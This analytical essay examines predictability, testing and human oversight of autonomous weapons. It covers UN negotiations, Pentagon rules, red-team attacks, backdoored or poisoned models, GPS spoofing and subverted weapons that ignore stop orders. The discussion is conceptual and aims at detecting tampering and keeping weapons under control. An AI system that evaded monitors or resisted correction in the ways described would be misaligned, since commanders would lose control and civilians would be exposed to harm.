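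The *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, a draft by the UN's GGE on LAWS, provisionally defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. At the 2026 talks, delegates argued over a paragraph on how predictable and reliable such weapons must be. According to a United Nations transcript, the United Arab Emirates and others questioned what standard the paragraph set. Singapore supported France and Australia, which wanted to restore the words "adequately or sufficiently".

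Because no weapon is perfectly predictable, a strict reader could conclude that every autonomous weapon fails an unqualified requirement for predictability. Adding a qualifier avoids this, but somebody then has to decide how much predictability is sufficient, and for which observer.

In a separate United Nations transcript, another delegation supported the draft's requirements for reliability, predictability and traceability, and for legal reviews that also cover substantial modifications. It also backed provisions on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Traceability would help investigators after an incident, but it wouldn't alert an operator to one in progress.

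Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the group later agreed on elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it should be binding. The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the conference gave the group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. The ICRC wanted states to immediately start negotiating a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. For now, the general law of war applies to these weapons, but no binding protocol under the convention sets a standard for their predictability.

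*Responsible by Design*, the September 2025 report of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, recommends that governments build responsibility into military AI from the design stage onwards. The Dutch government set up the commission, whose recommendations are advisory. Starting early is sensible for tamper detection, because an operator can't recognise altered behaviour unless someone has recorded the original behaviour.

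### Checking the parts and the code

An armed drone might search an area for enemy radars and attack any it finds. A saboteur could alter it before assembly by supplying a doctored component or planting a backdoor in its software.

Pentagon software rules in force since 8 September 2026 address part of this risk. They treat AI-written code as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The code must go through the same or similar security tests as code written by people, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security. Developers must also record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to produce or test the software.

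If someone later discovers that one of those models was compromised, the record will show which software to examine first, though not whether the code is safe. The drone's radar-recognition network needs a similar record, so that a buyer comparing it with another supplier's network knows whether both came from the same public model.

### Recording normal behaviour

The Department of Defense directive requires realistic tests, including an analysis of unexpected behaviour. Testers could keep the results as a baseline for detecting interference, though the directive doesn't expressly tell them to.

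The directive also refers to a state transition matrix, a table of how a weapon can switch between operating states. Suppose the drone can be launching, searching, tracking, attacking or returning. There are 20 possible switches between these five states. If the designers allow only eight, any of the other 12, such as a switch straight from launching to attacking, suggests a fault or tampering. The directive uses the matrix to determine when a changed weapon needs new tests, but an onboard monitor could also check every flight against it.

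For either use, the recorded flights would have to include bad weather and weak batteries as well as good conditions.

### Setting a threshold

The directive sets no required failure rate, detection rate or false alarm rate. It uses phrases such as "sufficient confidence" and assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The same official oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for every weapon component that doesn't use AI. For the AI, the task is to find testable requirements that put the department's ethical principles into practice.

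The firm numbers in the American documents from 2026 are mostly deadlines for officials, such as 90 days for updating the directive and 10 days for the legal review of an anti-drone weapon. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes the memorandum that sets the 10-day limit.

Proving that a weapon meets a numerical threshold can take many tests. Suppose a drone may attack the wrong target in no more than one engagement in 1,000. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need about 3,000 engagements in a row without a mistake. Sixty engagements without a mistake would show only that the rate was probably below one in 20. Simulation could supply thousands of engagements cheaply, but the results would be only as reliable as the simulated radars, weather and enemy.

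A failure rate from such tests also doesn't cover deliberate interference, because an enemy looks for the conditions in which the weapon fails. A more useful threshold would limit the damage an undetected attacker can do, as Urbina and colleagues proposed. For example, a requirement might be that on a 20-minute flight, a spoofer who knows how the detector works can't shift the drone's reported position by more than 50 metres without triggering an alarm, and that false alarms occur on no more than 1 per cent of flights.

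The CUSUM test from the earlier examples would fail this requirement badly, because with its threshold set for about 1 per cent false alarms per flight, it would allow a shift of about 2.4 kilometres in the worst case. The camera that recognises landmarks limited the error to 50 metres, so it would narrowly pass if its false alarms were rare enough. Designers could therefore use a requirement in this form to determine whether they need a second source of position.

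Armed forces have good reason to keep such figures from attackers, but they could publish their testing method so that outsiders can judge whether it is demanding enough.

### Red-team attacks

The directive requires weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and requires repeated cybersecurity tests. When a red team plays the enemy in a test, how demanding the test is depends on which countermeasures the testers consider realistic. They might reasonably exclude an attacker who knows the drone's exact state at every moment, but should probably include one who has learned how it flies from a few recorded missions, as Dash and colleagues did.

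Chebolu and colleagues showed in tests that injecting random errors is not enough. The red team should know the alarm rule and have time to adjust its attacks after each failure. It also needs runs without attacks to measure false alarms.

In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called SABER to build a red team for battlefield systems that use AI. The team is meant to combine attacks on AI models with cyberattacks and electronic warfare. This is valuable because a real enemy could jam the radar-hunting drone's satellite receiver and set up a decoy radar at the same time, and separate tests might miss how the two attacks interact.

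The most informative public results from 2025 and 2026, such as those from the Homeland Security tests of timing clocks and the TrojAI competitions on backdoors, come from outside weapons programmes. Neither the tests nor the competitions show how often a fielded weapon would detect an attack.

### Training and monitoring in use

The directive requires the armed services to certify that operators have had training in a weapon's capabilities and in using it with appropriate judgement. Operators and commanders must also understand the weapon's limitations, including those that enemy action may cause. The services must review this training periodically, but the directive sets no minimum score. An exam could count the spoofed flights an operator recognises and the normal flights they mistake for attacks, as the experiment at Duke did.

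Noticing odd behaviour may become a larger part of operators' work. In its revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished document, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If operators move from starting actions to watching them, they will have to stay alert through long periods when nothing goes wrong, which people do badly.

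The directive requires weapons in service to be monitored, mainly to find out when they need new tests. This monitoring covers many weapons over weeks, so it complements the onboard detector, which has to react in seconds. If drones over one province keep missing their turning points by 200 metres while those elsewhere fly accurately, the fleet's records will show a problem that no single operator could see. Under the directive, the Pentagon's test office sets the standards for collecting this data.

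A drone that explodes on its target destroys its own log, so its operators can later examine only the data they received by radio during the flight. Jamming can block that data, which may leave investigators with the least evidence about the weapons they most need to investigate.

### New tests after updates

A software update can fix a weakness, introduce a fault or carry a saboteur's code. After an update, testers must identify any new operating states and confirm that critical safety features still work. The test office can order additional tests of each new state. If the update changes how the weapon switches between states, the whole weapon may have to repeat operational testing.

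Engineers must also be able to reprogram weapons with AI quickly, to correct unintended behaviour. Frequent updates leave less time to test each one and give a saboteur with access to the update system more opportunities.

The directive requires a new senior review of a weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those approved earlier. Comparing each update with the approved version is a good safeguard, because if reviewers compared it only with the previous update, 20 small changes could add up to a very different weapon without any of them seeming substantial. But the directive doesn't define "substantially", so officials have to decide when a change is large enough to require a new review.

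Recent American policy favours faster approval. The anti-drone memorandum, signed on 28 September 2026, bars services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. It also directs them to accept test results from other parts of the department and to weigh the risk of delay. Limiting repeat reviews is reasonable for an unchanged radar moved between bases, but for a weapon whose software changes every month, the decision about which changes are material matters much more. A new spoofing technique could also create new risk without any change to the weapon.

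### Exercises and combat as tests

On 30 September 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth launched Project Agincourt to adopt autonomous systems faster and prepare a dedicated command by October 2027. In a letter reported in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the military buys in larger numbers. The letter gives no start date for operational testing. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists operational testing, training and deployment as the work of one joint task force. Combining these jobs could shorten the time between finding a weakness and fixing it, but the people judging a weapon would also be under pressure to deploy it.

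Combat exposes weapons to countermeasures that a test range may not reproduce. But when a drone disappears over enemy territory, its commander may never learn whether spoofing, a fault or gunfire caused the loss. Competitions and exercises are better for measuring detection, because the organisers know exactly when the interference began and can count the alarms that came before it.

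## The dispute over predictability in military autonomy

Supporters of predictable weapons argue that if nobody can foresee what a weapon will do, its commander can't control it or tell when someone has sabotaged it. Critics reply that an enemy can learn predictable behaviour too, and that armed forces want autonomy for situations they can't plan for. They add that in many battles nobody will be watching the weapon anyway.

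### Prediction and correction

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) defines control over an autonomous system as the operator's ability to predict what it will do, including when it will fail, and to correct it when it does something else. In the weapons he calls fully autonomous, nobody can intervene during the mission, so control depends entirely on what the operator predicted before launch.

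He compares weapons by their damage potential, the harm a failing weapon could do before anyone corrects it. His example is four weapons that attack radars and could all use the same seeker. He asks what would happen if the seeker mistook friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | What a person approves | Possible harm before correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HARM, a homing missile | A specific radar | One wrong target, during a flight of about four and a half minutes |
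| Harpy, a loitering munition | A search area | One wrong target, anywhere it can reach in over two and a half hours |
| Semi-autonomous drone (hypothetical) | Each target | One missile at a time |
| Fully autonomous drone (hypothetical) | A search area | Every missile on board, during a flight of 8 to 24 hours |

The seeker is equally unreliable in all four, so the difference in risk comes from how much the weapon can do before a person steps in.

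Scharre argues that complex systems may behave as expected in almost all conditions, but their operators can't be sure where those conditions end. On their first Pacific deployment, eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line. No test had revealed the line's effect on the software. A pilot in that position could reasonably have suspected a cyberattack. Gaps in testing make sabotage harder to recognise, because operators don't know how an uncompromised system behaves in untested conditions.

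### One flaw across a fleet

Weapons that run the same software share its flaws. Scharre cites a rate of 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines for some rigorously tested software. At that rate, the more than 20 million lines of code in the F-35 fighter would contain at least 2,000 errors and perhaps 10,000. Most would probably be harmless, but an enemy who found one worth exploiting could use it against every aircraft running that version of the software.

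Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, and each has a 1 per cent chance per day of attacking the wrong target. If the drones fail independently, about ten will fail each day, and almost never more than 25. If they all share one flaw, which some condition triggers on one day in 100, all 1,000 will fail on that day and none on the other 99. Both cases average ten failures a day, so a test report that gives only the average would not distinguish them.

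Operators can detect a single altered drone by comparing it with the others, but this doesn't work if a sabotaged update has changed all of them in the same way. In that case, operators have to compare the fleet's behaviour with a record from before the update.

According to Scharre, people protect an army against such mass failures because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake. That is plausible for soldiers who judge for themselves. If a hundred operators approve targets that one program recommends, and usually accept its advice, the differences between them offer much less protection.

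An army could instead buy software from several suppliers, so that one flaw affects only part of the fleet. Each version would then need its own tests and its own record of normal behaviour.

### How much predictability is enough

In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and a commander who can't foresee what a weapon will hit can't judge whether using it would meet that requirement.

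The main difficulty is defining "sufficiently". Holland Michel asks what level of predictability and understandability is appropriate "in any given instance of use", rather than seeking one level for all weapons. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, which announced his study, says nobody had made clear how to measure or enforce such thresholds. Delegates at the UN still had no agreed measure when they argued over "adequately or sufficiently" in 2026.

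One proposal is to vary the threshold with the stakes. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force air commodore, expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. Each state would set the required level for a class of system in national policy, and its weapon reviewers would apply it. He suggests that a decision to use a nuclear weapon might require a ten on a scale of zero to ten, and other uses of force a high score.

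The Dutch think tank HCSS (2025) makes a similar case for transparency. For use at sea, it recommends tools that explain a system's output in support of a particular operation. For use in space, where many parties depend on the same systems, it puts more weight on validating models so that one failure doesn't spread.

A variable threshold makes sense, since a wrong turn by a supply drone matters less than a wrong shot. But Boothby's scale has no units yet, and a score from ordinary tests could fall sharply once an enemy interferes. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) warns that poor or biased data may lead to unpredictable and harmful outcomes even without enemy involvement.

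Researchers also disagree about which weapons need new rules. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want separate rules for weapons that use modern AI, because existing treaties and principles don't distinguish them from older autonomous weapons. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) go further in *Stop Saying "AI"*, arguing that people should stop debating "military AI" as a single thing, because criticism of one type of system often doesn't apply to another. This is good advice for debates about predictability. Users of a Harpy know the rule it follows, but not which radar it will hit. Users of a neural network that recognises vehicles may also be unsure what it will treat as a vehicle.

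### The value of an explanation

The British campaign group Article 36 argues that users need a sufficient understanding of a weapon because "without that we will lose predictability". *Navigating the Minefield* (2025), by a fellow of the US Army War College, recommends investing in explainable AI to make autonomous weapons easier to interpret.

In 2024 the philosopher Nathan Wood warned against overvaluing explanation, because he thinks reliable prediction is enough for a well-drilled team. Boothby's Lieber Institute essay raises a problem for this view, which is that a system may give the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons. The same reasoning could later cause a disastrous mistake, after soldiers had learned in training to trust the system.

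How much an explanation helps to detect interference depends on the kind of attack. Suppose a spoofed drone turns left and reports that it did so because it was 400 metres east of its route. That is the true reason for the turn, but the position is false, and the explanation may reassure the operator. But if a network had a backdoor, and an explanation showed that it had classified a bus as a tank because of a small sticker on the bus's side, the operator would have a reason to investigate. Wood's warning is therefore more convincing for false signals than for altered models.

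Explanations also help after an incident. Boothby points out that when people make mistakes, others can usually find out what went wrong and learn from it. With AI this may take too long or be impossible, and the army might then keep using a sabotaged weapon.

### Enemies who learn the rules

During the Vietnam War, American aircraft dropped electronic sensors along jungle trails to find troops and trucks. Vietnamese soldiers drove animals past the sensors, played recordings of engines next to the microphones and left bags of urine beside devices that detected people by smell. Computers then directed bombers to empty stretches of jungle. The soldiers had learned what the system responded to, so they didn't need to alter the sensors.

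Scharre argues for predictability but acknowledges this drawback, which he calls "behavioral hacking" and lists among the risks of autonomous weapons. Suppose a drone treats jamming of its radio link as an attack and responds by striking the nearest radar. An enemy who discovered this could jam the drone near a neutral warship to make it strike the ship's radar.

Less predictable targeting would be a poor remedy. A drone that attacked the nearest radar only some of the time would be harder to exploit, but its commander would be less able to predict what it would hit. Requiring a second kind of evidence before an attack, such as a camera image of the ship, would make the trick harder without adding randomness.

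The objection is much stronger for flight paths, since an enemy who can predict a path can place a gun beneath it. As the patrol-route example showed, a shared secret can make a path predictable only to its operator. But a secret doesn't protect a fixed response. If the drone always climbs when it detects a missile, the enemy can learn that by firing a few missiles and watching.

### Adaptation as the purpose of autonomy

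The case for adaptation is that planners cannot list every situation and the right response to it, so a simple script is not enough. Scharre gives the example of a car in a crowded city. Nobody can say in advance exactly when it must stop or turn, so the car needs software that can work this out as it drives. A drone searching for mobile missile launchers faces the same problem, and an enemy is trying to make it harder.

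Supporters of predictability can accept this and still want limits on the result. Armies already command people this way. Under the doctrine of mission command, a commander states an operation's purpose and limits, and subordinates choose how to carry it out. But a commander knows from training and shared experience how a lieutenant is likely to interpret an order. Software may interpret the same order in a way that no lieutenant would, particularly in a situation unlike its training data.

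### Predictable outcomes and predictable movements

A possible compromise is to make the weapon's outcome predictable but not its movements. For example, a radar-hunting drone might be allowed to attack at most two radars of a certain type, inside a 20-by-20-kilometre square, before six in the evening. Within those limits, it could fly any path. Its commander could state the worst expected result before launch, but an enemy gunner couldn't tell where the drone would be in ten minutes.

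The dispute over predictability is mostly settled for evasive flying, because a commander rarely needs to know which side of a hill a drone will pass, and the enemy would benefit from knowing.

Detecting interference is harder to fit into the compromise, because a drone's movements give the earliest warning. A drone that turns off its planned route 30 kilometres from its target, flying at 40 metres per second, gives its operator about twelve minutes to react. If any path is acceptable, the operator may have no clear sign of a hijacking until the drone strikes the wrong place. A secret route known to the operator would restore the warning, but a drone that must keep to it can't fly around a newly discovered missile battery. The operator could allow detours and ask the drone to report each one, but this needs a radio link and would let a hijacker pass off a diversion as a detour.

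The outcome also depends on the enemy. The limits specify a type of radar, but the enemy chooses where to put its radars and could place one beside a hospital. A decoy transmitter could use up both missiles without the drone breaking any of its limits. The commander's prediction about the type of target would be correct, but the attack could still fail or be a crime.

During a crisis, a commander needs to foresee where an autonomous drone will fly as well as what it will attack. Scharre considers a fully autonomous drone that patrols a disputed area before any fighting has begun. It might attack a target that would be legitimate in war when its commander wanted no attack at all. Even if it held fire, the other side could mistake a sudden turn towards its border for the start of an attack.

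### When nobody is watching

A weapon's predictability helps reveal interference only if an operator has a working link to it and enough time to notice. Jamming can cut that link, and fighting can move too fast for the operator to spot a problem. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre describes what some Chinese scholars call a "battlefield singularity", a point at which war moves too fast for people to control. The Global Challenges Foundation warns that the scope for genuine human oversight shrinks as weapons get faster.

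If 200 drones in a swarm each attack one target over ten minutes, there is an attack every three seconds. The student pilots in the flight-simulator experiment took an average of 46.7 seconds to respond to false instrument readings. A supervisor who took that long to respond would stop the swarm after about 15 more attacks.

Even an attentive supervisor may not know to look for an error that never appeared in testing. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* explains that soldiers can watch for an error seen in tests, such as a camera mistaking trees for civilians. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for people, and no test revealed that error, they may not suspect a problem until after the shooting.

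Scharre describes control as a combination of prediction and correction. Prediction matters more when no supervisor can correct a weapon, so the lack of a supervisor does not justify making the weapon unpredictable. A commander who expects to lose contact with a drone has more reason to limit where it can go and how many shots it can fire.

Some supervision can also continue. Scharre notes that a drone needs relatively little bandwidth to send a person an image and the details of a proposed target, and that person could be in a nearby aircraft. They could then still approve a few important targets, though probably not 200 in ten minutes.

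The remaining option is for the weapon to monitor itself. Boothby wants testers to assess whether an AI system will reliably alert its operator when it isn't working as designed, whether because of hacking, corrupted software or a manufacturing fault. He concludes that testers need a complete list of possible causes and must test for each of them. But no list of attacks can be complete while enemies are inventing new ones. Boothby also recognises that a system can perform a task wrongly while working as designed. A drone that attacks a convincing decoy, for example, would have no malfunction to report, and without a communications link it couldn't alert its operator anyway. The monitor would have to stop the attack without the operator, which brings back the problem of enemies triggering false alarms to protect their targets.

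### Counterintelligence and human superiority

*Subverting Skynet* (2022), a paper from a conference on cyber conflict, argues that these weaknesses require more than better engineering. It uses "subversion" to mean exploiting a system's flaws to make it behave in unexpected ways. It identifies three ways an enemy can do this: manipulating the algorithm during design, poisoning the training data or altering the physical objects that the weapon responds to. Since technical fixes were unavailable, it proposes two strategic ones.

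The first is counterintelligence, which means finding and stopping the people who attempt subversion. Secret test signals and schedules fail against an insider who can read them, whereas a background investigation might identify that insider when sensor readings would not. But an agency can't measure how many saboteurs it has missed, so a commander will find it hard to know how much protection counterintelligence provides.

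The second is a force structure that maintains "human superiority", so that people can neutralise weapons that have turned against their own side. Supervision alone is not enough, because a subverted weapon may not respond to an order to stop, and then someone has to be able to destroy it. Scharre's report compares such a weapon to a "mad guard dog", which can disrupt operations even if it never attacks anyone.

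Human superiority could require a very large reserve. An army with 1,000 armed drones running one program would need enough other forces to defeat all 1,000. If the fleet were split equally among four programs with no common flaws, any one flaw would affect only 250 drones, and a much smaller reserve might be enough. This depends on the programs being independent and on the enemy not finding flaws in two of them at once.

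The claim that technical fixes are unavailable now looks too broad. Galileo's signatures expose altered navigation messages, and a scanner can find many fixed-output backdoors in language models. Neither helps against a truck disguised to fool a camera, so the paper's point that engineering alone doesn't cover all three routes still holds.

The paper accepts that both of its remedies make autonomous weapons less effective, and concludes that the challenges of deploying them currently outweigh the opportunities. Boothby expects states at war to decide otherwise. He writes that a state whose survival is at stake will vigorously pursue any technology that seems to offer a significant battlefield advantage. His prediction doesn't show that states would be right to do so.

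### Disagreements about facts and about risk

Experiments could settle part of this dispute. To find out how much free movement hides tampering, testers could fly the same drone on fixed and adaptive routes, have the same red team attack it on both, and count how many attacks the operators notice. To test Wood's view of explanation, they could give half of a group of operators explanations from the drone, some of them based on false positions, and give the other half none. Researchers could also measure how often programs from different suppliers make the same mistakes, which would show how much protection a mixed fleet provides.

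Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the results. The two fleets of 1,000 drones have the same average number of wrong attacks, but the first fleet's are spread out over time, while the second's are concentrated in a single day. Someone who fears mass casualties or an accidental war will prefer the first fleet, but someone who cares only about the total will see no difference.

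The same is true of a single decision to fire. Suppose two commanders agree that there is a 20 per cent chance that spoofing has given a drone the wrong target. One considers hitting the wrong target ten times as bad as missing the right one, and so holds fire above the earlier threshold of about 9 per cent. The other considers the two equally bad and holds fire only above 50 per cent. The first therefore holds fire and the second attacks. Better detection could change the 20 per cent estimate, but the commanders would still have to decide how to weigh a civilian's life against the lives of soldiers waiting for support.

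Diplomats face this problem when they ask for "sufficient" predictability. Testers can estimate whether a weapon attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 engagements or once in 10,000, but governments still have to decide which rate is acceptable. Civilians near the target usually have no part in that decision.
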